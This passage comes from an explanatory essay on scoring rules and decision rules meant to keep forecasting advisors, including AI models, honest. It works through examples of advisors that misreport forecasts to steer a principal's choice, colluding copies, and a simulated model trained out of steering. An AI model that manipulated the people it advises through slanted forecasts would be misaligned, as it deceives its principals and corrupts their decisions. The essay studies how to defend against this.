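The assumptions are a more serious problem. Wang and Pfeiffer require the principal's hint to come from the same kind of source as the advisors' hints and to be linked to them only through the outcome. If the principal liked a supplier because of a sales pitch that the advisors also saw, the advisors would earn money by predicting the effect of the pitch. The advisors also mustn't know which action the principal's hint concerns, or they would have no reason to be accurate about the other actions.

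A principal with no hint of its own can get one from an advisor that takes no part in the forecasting and receives a share of the profit. Alternatively, it can ask two advisors for their hints and pay them for agreeing, with a correction based on earlier tasks so that they gain nothing by giving the same answer every time. Both variants fail if the advisors collude. Wang and Pfeiffer simulated only the basic version, with three learning programs and a principal that also learned. After about five million rounds, the principal's decisions were as good as those of a statistical model that saw every hint.

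### Pay by results

The principal can reward the advisor for the right decision instead of trying to make it indifferent. In the supplier example, the principal could pay an advisor 1% of the value of the result. The advisor would then expect $500 if it recommended action 1 and $250 if it recommended action 2, so the principal can follow its recommendation every time.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer find that the principal can keep the recommendation honest while also learning the advisor's estimate of the recommended action's expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how much the principal values an outcome. The principal obtains this estimate by selling the advisor shares in the project at rising prices.

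Suppose each share pays $1 if delivery is on time and nothing otherwise. The first of 1,000 shares costs almost nothing, and the price rises steadily to $1 for the last. An advisor that recommends action 1 and believes the action has a 0.5 chance of success stops buying when the price reaches $0.50. It pays $125 for 500 shares and expects them to return $250, for a profit of $125. If it exaggerated its confidence and bought 700 shares, its expected profit would fall to $105. If it recommended action 2 and bought the best number of shares for that action, it would expect a profit of only $31.25.

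This scheme is the Brier score plus a bonus for on-time delivery. The advisor's profit equals $500 × (y − (p − y)²), where p is the price at which it stops buying and y is 1 for on-time delivery and 0 for late delivery. For an honest advisor, the expected profit is $500 times the square of the true chance of success. This curve still bends upwards, so honesty still maximises expected profit, but the bonus makes the curve rise all the way as the chance of success goes from 0 to 1. A forecast of near-certain failure is therefore the worst paid, whereas under the Brier score alone it was among the best paid.

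The expected utility reveals the whole forecast only when there are just two possible outcomes. Suppose on-time delivery is worth 1, delivery a week late is worth 0.5 and no delivery is worth 0. A supplier that is certain to be a week late has the same expected utility as one that is equally likely to deliver on time or never. The principal might want to know which kind of supplier it is hiring, but Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, it can't reward the advisor for revealing this without corrupting the recommendation. Any extra payment for getting the details right would be worth more for some suppliers than for others, so the advisor would sometimes recommend a slightly worse supplier to earn it.

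Pay by results also depends on the principal's preferences. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable payment rule exists only if a convex function, one that never bends downwards, can represent how the principal ranks the possible forecasts. Anyone who maximises expected value meets this condition, but a sports league that wants the most evenly matched game does not, because it prefers a 50% chance of a home win to both 0% and 100%. No payment based on the result will therefore lead an advisor to recommend the closest match.

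Several advisors can hold shares in the same project, but the principal must then give up some attractive features of a prediction market. No advisor may bet against the project, since it would then profit from giving bad advice. Nor can the principal generally pay advisors according to how much they changed its mind. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that an advisor must earn the same for two pieces of evidence if both give it the same expectations about the result and about what the other advisors know. This holds even when one piece would overturn the decision and the other would change nothing, so an advisor with nothing useful to add can still expect to be paid. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each advisor's share in advance, according to how much the principal would be willing to pay for that advisor's information.

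### One advisor recommends and another forecasts

A principal that wants both a good decision and a full forecast can divide the work between experts. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which one expert sometimes knows the best action and a second knows the outcome probabilities for every action. If the first expert recommends an action, the principal always takes it, pays the first expert in proportion to the utility obtained, and pays the second for the accuracy of its forecast for that action. If the first expert has no recommendation, the second recommends an action and is paid by results.

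Oesterheld later proposed a simpler version in an exchange with Hudson. Advisor A always recommends an action, advisor B always forecasts its result, and the principal always follows A's recommendation. In the supplier example, A might receive 1% of the value of the result and B might receive $1,000 × (1 − squared error). A expects $500 from recommending action 1, and B then expects $750 from an honest forecast. B would rather forecast action 2, which would pay it $812.50 on average, but it has no influence over the choice. The principal spends $1,250 on average.

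The scheme works even if the two advisors know different things, but it doesn't pool their knowledge. If A wrongly believes that action 1 has a 0.2 chance of success, it will recommend action 2, and B's forecast comes too late to correct the mistake. Letting A see B's forecasts for both actions before it makes a recommendation would help, but would also give B a reason to mislead A.

The roles must also stay separate in practice. If one firm ran both advisors, it would weigh the $62.50 that B gains from a switch to action 2 against what A loses. At a 1% share, A loses $250, so the firm would not change the recommendation. At 0.1%, A loses only $25, so the firm would gain by recommending the worse supplier.

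### Does the principal have to spell out what it wants?

Hudson objects that pay by results would require the principal to have a utility function, a rule that values every possible outcome in advance. In the exchange with Oesterheld, Hudson added that a principal able to write down the right function could train an AI to maximise it, without forecasts. Hudson's alternative, which scores advisors against each other, requires the principal only to compare their forecasts and choose.

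Oesterheld replied that the principal never has to write the function down. It can wait until after delivery, judge how good that one result was, and pay accordingly. It can even make the choice itself, by asking a single advisor for full forecasts of every action, picking the action it likes best and then paying by results. Oesterheld thinks Hudson's scheme is harder for the principal, because a forecast of a complicated outcome is huge and comparing several means weighing many events that will never happen. People also tend to make systematic mistakes about risk, so an advisor might learn to find actions whose forecasts merely look good.

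Hudson thought it safer for a person to look at the forecasts and choose than to let a stated utility function decide, because a function pushes the search towards whatever it leaves out, while a person comparing forecasts doesn't push it in any particular direction. Oesterheld answered that this is no reason to prefer either scheme, since the principal can choose from forecasts in both.

Oesterheld seems right that judging one result afterwards is much easier than specifying every value beforehand. The principal must still give the result a number, not just a ranking, because the size of the payment determines which risks the advisor will recommend. Hudson's objection that the result may change the principal's values, or its ability to report them honestly, is harder to answer. An advisor paid according to the principal's verdict gains from any action that leads to a favourable one, even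 if it leaves the principal misinformed. An advisor paid for accuracy about delivery dates has no such motive, provided someone can check the dates independently.

Oesterheld accepted that Hudson's scheme has one clear advantage, but gave it little weight. Scoring advisors against each other, as Hudson proposes, can serve almost any consistent ranking of forecasts, including that of the league that wants an even match, while pay by results works only for principals that maximise expected utility and for some others.

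## Scoring advisors against each other so that steering gains nothing

Hudson's scheme pays an advisor for being more accurate than its rivals. Each advisor receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores. Once the principal has taken an action and seen the outcome, advisor i's payment is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − [sum of s(pⱼ) over the other advisors] / (n − 1) + h

Here n is the number of advisors, pᵢ is advisor i's forecast for the action taken, and s is a strictly proper score that treats the outcomes alike, such as the log or Brier score. The term h is an optional extra payment that can depend on the other advisors' reports but not on advisor i's own. If h is zero, the payments add up to zero, so the principal pays nothing.

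The formula predates its use against steering. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposed paying each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others, for use in betting and fixed-budget surveys. Hudson showed the effect of this subtraction when the forecasts determine which action the principal takes.

### Why predictability cancels out

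Boeken and colleagues explain that the log score, like the Brier score, combines a penalty for unpredictability with a penalty for error. An honest forecast for action 1 scores −0.693 on average, all of it due to unpredictability. A forecast of 0.20 averages −0.916, and the extra 0.223 is error. The principal scores every advisor on the same outcome, so they all lose the same amount to unpredictability, and subtracting the others' average score from an advisor's own removes it. An advisor's expected payment is then the others' average error minus its own.

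Suppose that advisor B is honest and advisor A reports 0.20 for action 1, hoping that the principal will take the more predictable action 2:

| A's forecast for action 1 | Action taken | A's own log score | B's own log score | A's zero-sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 1 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.20, and the principal follows A | 2 | −0.562 | −0.562 | 0 |
| 0.20, and the principal follows B | 1 | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |

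If A steers the principal away from action 1, both advisors' own scores rise by the same amount, so A gains no advantage over B. If the principal takes action 1 anyway, A loses 0.223 to B. A also can't gain by making the outcome harder to predict, since that would lower B's score just as much.

The cancellation applies only to the influence an advisor has through its forecasts. An advisor that could also delay a shipment might forecast a late delivery, cause it, and outscore rivals that forecast an on-time delivery.

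The advisors must also have no influence over how the outcome is judged. Suppose an AI judge reads the file, including the advisors' reports, and rules on whether the delivery was on time. Della Penna (2026) proves in *Beyond Self-Resolution* that if the reports can shift the probabilities of the judge's verdicts by at most ε, the expected advantage of honest reporting shrinks by at most 2Lε, where L is the gap between the highest and lowest possible payments. At $1,000 times the Brier score, zero-sum payments run from −$1,000 to $1,000, so L is $2,000. An honest report of 0.50 for action 1 earns $90 more on average than a report of 0.20. The bound guarantees that honesty still pays more only if the shift is below 2.25 percentage points. The log score has no such guarantee unless the principal caps its payments, which otherwise have no lower limit.

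A principal with a single advisor can also keep unpredictable outcomes from affecting the advisor's average score if it sees several outcomes of the same action. Suppose the chosen supplier makes n deliveries and a share m of them arrive on time. Boeken and colleagues charge the advisor (m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1), where f is its forecast. An honest advisor's average charge is zero however erratic the supplier is. But a lone advisor is then indifferent between the actions, so it loses nothing by giving a false forecast that leads the principal to choose the worse one. A rival can profit from correcting that forecast.

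### Hudson's theorem, step by step

Advisors may disagree, so the principal needs a rule for combining their forecasts. Under the optimistic-max rule, the principal believes the most favourable forecast it receives for each action, then takes the action that looks best. Hudson assumes at least two advisors, all of whom know the true chances. If their scores are also zero-sum, honesty is an equilibrium under this rule. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the best action and every advisor is honest about that action.

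An advisor that reports honestly has no error, so its expected payment is at least zero, whatever the others report and whichever action the principal takes. Every advisor has this option, so each must expect at least zero in any equilibrium. Since the payments add up to zero, each must expect exactly zero, and none can expect more by changing its report.

This rules out overstating a bad action's prospects. Suppose A forecasts 0.60 for action 2, and the principal believes A and takes it. The principal ignores the less favourable forecast, so B can report the true 0.25 without changing the choice. B then expects to earn 0.253 at A's expense.

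It also rules out understating the best action. Suppose A puts action 1 at 0.20 and nobody overstates action 2. If B reports the true 0.50, the principal believes B and takes action 1. B collects 0.916 if delivery is on time and pays 0.470 if it is late, for an average gain of 0.223. If both advisors put action 1 at 0.20, the principal takes action 2 and both earn zero, but either could earn 0.223 by switching to the truth.

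In the only remaining reports, every advisor puts action 1 at exactly 0.50 and none puts action 2 higher. A lone advisor's lie about action 1 was never tested, but here one honest rival ensures that it is.

Some false forecasts about action 2 can persist in equilibrium, because the principal never takes it, but under the log score they can't be too extreme. If A put action 2 at 0.05, B could report just over 0.50 for it. The principal would then take action 2, and B's forecast, though also false, would score about 0.09 higher than A's on average. The log score therefore allows only forecasts between about 0.08 and 0.50. The Brier score penalizes extreme errors less, so it allows anything from 0 to 0.50.

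The theorem describes equilibria but not how advisors would reach one. It also depends heavily on shared knowledge, and the motive to steer can return when the advisors know different things.

### Four ways to settle a disagreement

Optimistic-max asks a lot of the principal. If nine advisors put an action at 0.10 and a tenth puts it at 0.90, the principal must act on the 0.90. This never happens in equilibrium, but the principal has to be willing to do it, and Hudson doubts that a real decision-maker would throw away so much information. Hudson therefore considers three other rules:

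| Rule | What the principal does | Advisors needed | Honesty about actions not taken | Effect of small errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic-max | Believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the best | Two or more | Costs nothing | Small |
| Mean-max | Averages the forecasts for each action and takes the best | Exactly two | Costs nothing | Small |
| Random-max | Picks one advisor at random and takes the action it rates highest | Two or more | Costs nothing | Small |
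| Disagreement-seeking-max | Takes an action on which forecasts differ, or the best if none differ | Two or more | Strictly pays | Possibly severe |

Mean-max uses every forecast, which makes it the most natural of the four, but with three or more advisors it can get stuck on the worse action. Suppose the true chances are 0.90 for action 1 and 0.60 for action 2, and three advisors all report 0.05 for action 1 and 0.60 for action 2. The principal takes action 2 and everyone earns zero. One advisor then tries to get action 1 chosen by reporting 1 for it and 0 for action 2. The averages become 0.37 and 0.40, so the principal still takes action 2, and the dissenter has only lowered its own score. With two advisors, the dissenter could have succeeded by reporting the true 0.90 for action 1 and 0.20 for action 2. The averages would have been 0.475 and 0.40, and the principal would never have tested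 the false forecast for action 2.

The problem disappears if advisors can act together, because all the others can then jointly oppose a false forecast and share the gain. Hudson's 2024 preprint also proposed occasionally leaving one advisor out of the average, but the conference version omits it.

Mean-max also requires that a principal who prefers one forecast to another still prefers the first after mixing both with the same third forecast. Anyone who maximises expected utility meets this condition, but the sports league that wants an even match does not. If one advisor gave the home side no chance and another said it was certain to win, the average of their forecasts would look like a perfectly even game.

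Under random-max, an advisor that understates action 1 at 0.20 gains nothing when the principal follows it and loses 0.223 when the principal follows its honest rival. With two advisors, its average loss is about 0.11, half the loss under optimistic-max.

Disagreement-seeking-max gives the strongest guarantee, because honesty about every action is the only equilibrium. If one advisor lies about any action and the others don't, the principal takes an action on which the forecasts differ, and the liar loses. If all tell the same lie, any of them can profit by telling the truth instead. But the rule can force a bad decision over a rounding error. Suppose A and B both give action 1 a 0.500 chance of on-time delivery, while A gives action 2 a chance of 0.250 and B gives it 0.251. The principal must then take action 2, which roughly halves the chance of on-time delivery.

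Such errors do little harm under the other rules. If every forecast is honest and off by at most 0.02, the principal picks the wrong supplier only when the suppliers' true chances of delivering on time are within 0.04 of each other. If on-time delivery is worth $100,000, that mistake costs at most $4,000. Disagreement-seeking-max could cost the principal $25,000 in the running example, so it is better suited to proofs than to practical use.

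### Why the score has to be zero-sum

Hudson also proves that the zero-sum score above is the only symmetric score that can give these guarantees for every consistent ranking a principal might have. The argument is roughly that symmetry gives all honest advisors the same expected payment. If that payment were higher under action 2 than under action 1, they would all gain by steering the principal to action 2. The expected payment must therefore be the same for every action, however predictable its outcome, and subtracting the rivals' scores achieves this.

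The paper's theorem omits a condition that Hudson gives in an informal account of the same work. The condition is that honesty about whichever action the principal takes must be strictly best. Without it, a designer could change the payments for combinations of reports that never occur in equilibrium, and the guarantees would still hold even though the score would no longer have the zero-sum form. The conference version includes the condition in its definition of the goal, but not in the theorem.

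Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in. That is a fair conclusion for symmetric scores, but the theorem doesn't cover every other scheme. For example, it doesn't cover paying by results, which treats good and bad outcomes differently, or having one advisor recommend and another forecast, which gives the advisors different roles. Della Penna lists zero-sum scores as one of several known ways around Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result, along with random choice, compensation rules and proxies.

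### Honest forecasts for actions the principal rarely takes

A principal may also want accurate forecasts for the runner-up actions. For example, a developer might use them to train another model to propose better actions. Chen and colleagues obtain such forecasts by giving every action, even a terrible one, some chance of being chosen. With zero-sum scores, the principal can exclude the terrible actions.

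Suppose there is also a third supplier, with a 0.01 chance of delivering on time. The principal gives the favourite action most of the probability and a 1% chance to every other action whose most favourable forecast is at least 0.20. In equilibrium, the advisors are honest about actions 1 and 2, and the third supplier has no chance of being selected. If the advisors all understated action 2 to keep it out of the draw, any one of them could bring it back with an honest forecast and expect to profit. If an advisor overstated the third supplier's chance of delivering on time, the other advisors would win money whenever the draw selected that supplier.

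Hudson proves this for optimistic principals whose draw meets three conditions:

- Improving the forecast for an action never removes that action from the draw.
- Worsening the forecast for an action never removes a different action.
- Changing the forecast for an action outside the draw, without bringing it in, leaves the other chances alone.

The principal chooses with the same probabilities it would have used if it had known the truth. It therefore only has to promise random draws it would accept with full knowledge, which is much easier to believe than a promise to risk a catastrophe.

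It also doesn't need to divide scores by the chance of each action, so payments stay moderate and nobody has to know the exact chances. But the incentive is weaker. If advisors are paid $1,000 times the log score, one that reports 0.40 instead of 0.25 for action 2 loses about $50 if the principal takes that action. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected loss is 50 cents. Dividing by the chance would restore the expected loss to $50, but it would also bring back the huge payments. The principal also still bears the cost of sometimes taking the worse supplier.

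### Searching through many actions

Conditional forecasts can influence the events they predict unless the actions are specific enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner choosing between restaurants. If the forecasts cover each restaurant but not each dish, an advisor can still influence what the diner orders, perhaps by predicting that the diner won't enjoy the meal, which encourages a cheap order. Describing actions in more detail fixes this but multiplies the number of actions. Sixteen suppliers, eight delivery schedules and eight payment plans make 1,024 possible contracts.

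The principal can search these contracts in ten comparisons. It splits them into two halves and asks the advisors what will happen if it chooses from each half. It keeps the half with the better forecast, splits it again, and continues until one contract is left. The last comparison is between two single contracts, so the main theorem applies and the principal chooses the better one. The advisors can foresee this, so an honest forecast for any pair is a forecast for its better member. The same reasoning applies to each earlier comparison, so an honest forecast for each half is a forecast for the best contract in it.

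Hudson then shortens the search to a single comparison. The principal first asks one advisor to predict which contract the principal will choose, and pays for accuracy in the ordinary way. The principal then compares the predicted contract with the set of all the others. The search ends at the best contract whichever one the advisor names, so the best contract is the only correct answer.

Both versions assume the advisors know which of 1,024 contracts is best by the principal's own standards. Small errors can also add up. If forecasts may be off by 0.02, each comparison can lower the chance of success by up to 0.04, so ten comparisons could lower it by as much as 0.40. For the search, Hudson's proof also requires the extra payment h to be zero. For instance, a fee for every round would make advisors prefer whichever half took longer to search, though a single fee agreed in advance would not.

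### When the forecast can't be conditional

Zero-sum scores help less when the principal can't list the possible reactions to a forecast, as with a newspaper whose readers may all withdraw their money. In Hudson's version, one advisor, named in advance, publishes a forecast. The others see it and submit their own in secret, and the principal scores them all against each other.

In the example of the supplier whose bank tightens credit after a low forecast, with the strength of influence at 1/3, a lone advisor would forecast 0, making the true chance 1/6. If A published that forecast, B could submit 1/6 and win 0.028. A can avoid losing only by publishing a forecast that equals the true chance it produces, which here is 0.25. In general, if at least one such forecast exists, every advisor reports the same one in equilibrium.

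In the bank-run example, the forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all earn A exactly zero, so A no longer has a reason to push the chance of a run towards an extreme, but it also has no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. Hudson regards this as a second-best solution that might still end in disaster. The method also depends on naming in advance which advisor's forecast will be published. If the principal collects all the forecasts and then publishes one at random, honest forecasting may no longer be an equilibrium.

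There may also be no honest forecast. Hudson describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can match the true chance, because a forecast of 70% or less makes it 90% and a higher one makes it 20%. The forecast that pays best is exactly 70%, which leaves the patient without extra care.

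Conditional forecasts alone don't stop an advisor from gaining by steering the decision. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A lone advisor can correctly forecast the 90% but falsely put the chance of death with extra care at 95%. The unit then withholds the care, and the advisor's expected log score is −0.325, against −0.500 for honesty. Adding a rival removes this gain if the unit is an optimistic principal, meaning that it acts on the most favorable forecast. The rival's honest forecast of 20% then gets the patient extra care, and the advisor that forecast 95% has an expected score about 1.9 lower than its rival's.

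### Who pays for the work

Two advisors that make the same honest forecasts always get equal scores, so each earns exactly zero whatever happens. This also removes a risk-averse advisor's reason to shift its forecasts towards 0.5. If its rivals are honest and know the same things, an honest report earns it zero for certain, and any other report is a gamble that loses on average. But when every advisor earns zero, the scores don't pay any of them for their work.

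Suppose the principal has already chosen a supplier. The supplier is equally likely to be reliable, with a 0.75 chance of being on time, or unreliable, with a 0.25 chance. An advisor can find out which by spending $40 on research, and otherwise it reports 0.50. Research improves its expected Brier score by 0.0625, or $62.50 at $1,000 times the score. Before any fee, an advisor can expect:

| | Rival does research | Rival does none |
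|---|---|---|
| Advisor does research | −$40 | +$22.50 |
| Advisor does none | −$62.50 | $0 |

Each advisor does better by researching, whatever the other does, so both research and both lose $40. Both would foresee this loss and refuse to take part. Paying each advisor a fixed fee of at least $40 solves the problem. With a $40 fee, the principal pays $80 in total whatever the outcome. If it instead scored the two advisors separately and paid each $1,000 × (1 − squared error), it would expect to pay $1,625 in total.

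A fixed fee can persuade advisors to take part, but it gives them no reason to do the research, because it adds the same amount to every cell of the table. If the research cost $100, both would take the fee and report 0.50. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* makes the general point that a score can reward honest reports and still pay too little for costly research. The principal would have to raise the $1,000 multiplier above $1,600 so that an advisor gains more than $100 by doing the research. With zero-sum scores, raising the multiplier doesn't increase the principal's total payment, because the advisors pay the larger amounts to each other.

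It does put more money at risk. At $1,600 times the Brier score, an advisor could lose up to $1,600 on one forecast, so a principal would have to pay each advisor a $1,600 fee to ensure that none ever owed money. Paying a lone advisor can be much cheaper in that case. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) shows that if payments can't be negative, a principal needs a budget of 2c/p to get an advisor to do research that costs c and reveals the answer with probability p. That comes to $200 for $100 of research that always succeeds.

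The best score for encouraging research isn't the best for drawing out exact probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* finds an optimal rule under which payment depends only on the outcome and on whether the report is above or below the advisor's starting belief. An advisor whose starting belief was above 0.25 would then lose nothing by reporting 0.01 instead of 0.25, and Hudson's theorem wouldn't apply, because it requires a strictly proper score. The principal could make the score strictly proper by mixing in a small amount of the Brier score, but this would somewhat weaken the incentive for research.

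The fee can depend on the other advisors' reports, for instance by being higher when those reports indicate that the question is hard. It must not depend on the action taken, because a fee of $500 for action 1 and $600 for action 2 would bring back the motive to steer that the subtraction removed.

Even a well-designed fee pays for some redundant research. In Hudson's setting all the advisors know the same things, so the principal learns nothing new from the second advisor's research, and half of the total payment serves only to keep the advisors honest. Advisors still have little reason to study actions they expect the principal to reject, but an advisor that discovers an overlooked good action can profit, because it can get the principal to take that action and then forecast the result better than its rivals.

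A constant fee makes no difference to a model in training, but it matters when a firm collects the reward as money. If one firm runs all the advisors, it collects the same total whatever they report, so the payments give it no reason to make any of them accurate.

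## When the competing advisors know different things

Hudson's theorem assumes that every advisor knows the true chances, but principals usually consult several advisors because they know different things.

### An ignorant rival

Suppose that advisor A knows the true chances, 0.50 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. Advisor B knows nothing about either supplier and honestly reports 0.50 for both. The principal uses the mean-max rule and takes the action with the higher average forecast. A reports the true 0.25 for action 2 and decides what to report for action 1:

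| A's forecast for action 1 | Average for action 1 | Average for action 2 | Action taken | A's log score | B's log score | A's zero-sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 0.500 | 0.375 | 1 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.350 | 0.375 | 2 | −0.562 | −0.693 | +0.131 |

B's forecast of 0.50 gets the same score whatever happens, so subtracting B's score from A's only subtracts a constant. A therefore has the same incentives as a lone advisor, and its gain of 0.131 comes from the same reward for predictable outcomes.

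In general, a well-informed advisor gains most when the principal takes the action its rival is most wrong about. For example, Hudson's early work on the scheme describes two models that forecast how users will rate films. They are equally good, except that one always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The other then gains whenever users watch *Pulp Fiction*, whether or not they enjoy it.

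Changing the decision rule to optimistic-max removes the lie, but the principal could still choose the worse supplier. The principal would believe B's 0.50 for action 1, so A could no longer make that action look worse. But it would also believe B's 0.50 for action 2, and the two suppliers would look equally good. If B's guess for action 2 had been 0.51, the principal would have chosen the worse supplier without any lie from A.

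### A subsidy works like an ignorant rival

In a subsidised decision market, the opening forecasts have the same effect as B's forecasts. If both markets open at 0.50 and pay $1,000 times the improvement in log score, a trader that knows the truth earns nothing when the principal takes action 1 and expects to earn $131 when it takes action 2. A faced the same payments against B. The opening forecasts are fixed, and they remove the trader's motive to steer the decision only if they happen to be equally wrong about every action.

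The principal can't drop the subsidy. Ostrovsky (2012) points out in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* that there would be no trading without a source of profit. A rational trader who can win only at the expense of other rational traders should suspect that anyone willing to bet knows something it doesn't. Hudson's scheme avoids this problem by having every advisor report, for a fixed fee if necessary.

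### Forecasting what being chosen reveals

Differences in knowledge also change which forecast pays best, even if no advisor is trying to influence the decision. Suppose both advisors know that supplier 1 delivers on time 60% of the time, and that supplier 2 either always delivers on time or never does. Advisor A thinks there is a 59% chance that supplier 2 always does, while advisor B has inspected the supplier and knows which is true.

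If B is honest and the principal averages the forecasts, the principal chooses supplier 2 only when B has reported 1. A's forecast for supplier 2 is therefore scored only when that supplier is certain to be on time. If the penalty is $1,000 times the Brier score, A expects to lose $99 by reporting its true belief of 0.59 and nothing by reporting 1. A's best report is the chance that the action succeeds given that the principal chooses it, and that choice reveals what B knows.

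The principal still picks the right supplier here, but only because B is honest. If A reports 1 for supplier 2 and B knows that supplier 2 never delivers on time, B can report 0.21. The average is then 0.605, so the principal chooses supplier 2 and B wins $956 from A.

The numbers come from a dispute about futarchy, Hanson's proposal to govern by decision market. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025), describes a market whose operator will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price and cancel all bets on the other. One coin lands heads 60% of the time. The other has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Traders should pay more for the second coin, because if others discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and everyone who bet on it will get their money back.

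Dynomight also proves that no payment formula can always make traders bid their true beliefs if a low final price cancels the bets. Two traders may agree about what will happen if the price ends high but disagree about what would happen otherwise. Any given bid then has the same expected payment for both, so their bids can't reveal the disagreement.

One reader replied that the bias fades for an option that is about to win. In a market on cancer treatments, traders might overprice amputating the left leg, because there is a 1% chance that scans will show it is the best treatment and they expect a refund otherwise. But if the price rose so high that doctors would amputate whatever the scans showed, traders would sell. If the reader is right, the market could still select the best action, even though its forecasts for the others would be unreliable.

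In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson proposes to fix the bias through timing. The bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. Hanson would let people with inside information trade, and would announce the decision time shortly beforehand so that traders needn't worry about later information changing the choice. A test of the two coins in a real market gave some support to both sides. Traders priced the second coin far above the first, but its price was right by the close, a day after the organiser had revealed which kind of coin it was.

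Hanson warns against letting new information arrive between an advisor's forecast and the decision. This happens when advisors submit forecasts at the same time, because each advisor's forecast is new information to its rivals. To avoid this, the advisors would have to see one another's forecasts and revise their own before the principal acts.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* questions whether timing is enough. Its example is a market vote on a giant bronze bull for Times Square. Suppose the bull would lower national welfare by 5 points, good and bad times are equally likely and differ by 50 points, and traders approve the bull in 80% of good times and 20% of bad ones. Average welfare is then 25 points higher when they approve the bull than when they reject it, so prices favour a harmful project. The article argues that this bias is worst when information is widely scattered,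 which is also when a principal most needs several advisors. However, its model assumes the link between approval and good times instead of deriving it from how traders behave. If the principal acts at once on prices that everyone can see, approval gives traders no information beyond those prices.

Random choice solves both problems if the principal adjusts the zero-sum scores as Chen and colleagues adjust ordinary ones. Against the ignorant rival, A would then expect a score of 0.131 for reporting honestly and −0.092 for reporting 0.20. But the principal must again be willing to take any action, however bad.

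### A disaster that nobody tests

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, described an obstacle that arises even when the advisor gains nothing from steering the decision. A program can take either $5 or $10, and it picks the option that an internal market of traders prices higher. One trader holds most of the market's wealth. It prices the $5 option correctly but prices the $10 option at almost nothing, so the program takes $5. The market then cancels the bets on $10, so the trader keeps its money and can do the same next time. Other traders value the $10 option correctly but have too little money to move its price.

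An optimistic principal largely avoids this problem, because one honest rival, however poor, can get the $10 option tested. Oesterheld considers this optimism and the missing subsidy the two important differences between Hudson's scheme and Hanson's markets.

But optimism works well only when the advisors know much the same things. Suppose everyone knows that supplier 1 has a 0.50 chance of being on time. Supplier 2's chance is 0.40, but each of five advisors has to estimate it. Their estimates are honest and independent, and each is equally likely to be 0.15 too high or 0.15 too low. A single estimate of 0.55 is enough to mislead an optimistic principal, so the principal picks the wrong supplier 97% of the time. A principal that averages the estimates picks the wrong supplier only when all five are too high, which happens 3% of the time.

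A shrewd advisor would allow for this by lowering its forecast, because that forecast determines the decision only when all the others are lower. That might improve the decision, but the advisor would no longer be reporting its own belief. The principal therefore faces a trade-off. Acting on the most optimistic forecast tests a false warning but ignores most of what the advisors know. If the principal averages the forecasts instead, everyone's knowledge is used, but the false warning goes untested.

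### Making the advisors more alike

The principal could restore the theorem's assumption by using copies of one model. Each copy would then have to treat the other's forecast as fixed. If it instead reasoned that the other copy would make the same choice, the two could coordinate. A second identical copy also adds no knowledge.

A reader of Hudson's early work suggested giving two copies of a model slightly different inputs. If the model forecasts ratings from 1,000 past ratings, a developer could change ten of them at random for each copy, so that neither had a predictable advantage. Hudson replied that a tiny change in the input might cause a sudden jump in a forecast, and that a model expecting such jumps might distort its reports.

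Hudson later tested a similar idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The test used dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network, to get two different forecasts from one model, and trained each forecast against the other. Both accuracy and the principal's results improved. When a model had already learned to steer, this method removed the steering faster than training against an identical copy did. The results are encouraging, but dropout causes errors at random, so neither forecast had a lasting advantage on a particular action. The experiment therefore didn't test the case of the ignorant rival.

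Separate models of similar ability might also be good enough, because small differences in knowledge make steering rarely worth the risk. Suppose that B is right about action 1 but puts action 2 at 0.27 instead of 0.25. At $1,000 times the log score, A would gain only about $1 if the principal switched to action 2. To cause that switch under mean-max, A would have to report less than 0.02 for action 1. If A reported 0.01 and the principal took action 1 anyway, A would lose about $1,614. The lie therefore pays only if A is more than 99.9% sure that it will work, compared with 63% against the ignorant rival. Hudson treats similar ability as a stopgap and doesn't expect it to hold for sufficiently powerful models, which might be able to predict both their rivals' mistakes and the principal's choice.

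### Would repeated forecasts converge?

Hudson spent much of the project looking for a scoring rule and decision rule that would keep advisors honest despite private information, and came to doubt that any exist. He presumably had in mind principals that won't randomise over every action, since the adjusted scores above already keep advisors honest when the principal is willing to do so.

Hudson instead conjectures that advisors could reach the right answer by making public forecasts over several rounds. If they start from the same assumptions and then receive private information, some pair of rules should make their forecasts converge on the one they would make if they pooled everything they knew. The hard part of proving this is ruling out that an advisor could lie in early rounds to profit in later ones.

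Ostrovsky proved a result of this kind for ordinary prediction markets, including those that use Hanson's market scoring rule. Each of a fixed group of traders has part of the information and may bluff or hold back. If the question is "separable", the forecast still converges in every equilibrium to the value the traders would calculate by pooling their information.

A question fails this condition if every trader's own information could point to the same forecast even though their combined information shows that it is wrong. Suppose supplier 2 delivers on time if it has both installed new software and converted its warehouse, or done neither, and delivers late otherwise. All four combinations are equally likely. One advisor knows about the software and the other about the warehouse. Each honestly forecasts a 0.50 chance of on-time delivery and learns nothing from hearing the other forecast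 the same, though together they know the answer for certain. No number of rounds of honest forecasts would reveal it, so Hudson's conjecture needs a condition that excludes such cases.

The proof uses a hypothetical outsider who updates their beliefs by watching the forecasts. Those beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the answer was still in doubt, separability would guarantee that some trader could expect a worthwhile profit from revising the forecast. That trader would be passing up profit round after round, which can't happen in equilibrium.

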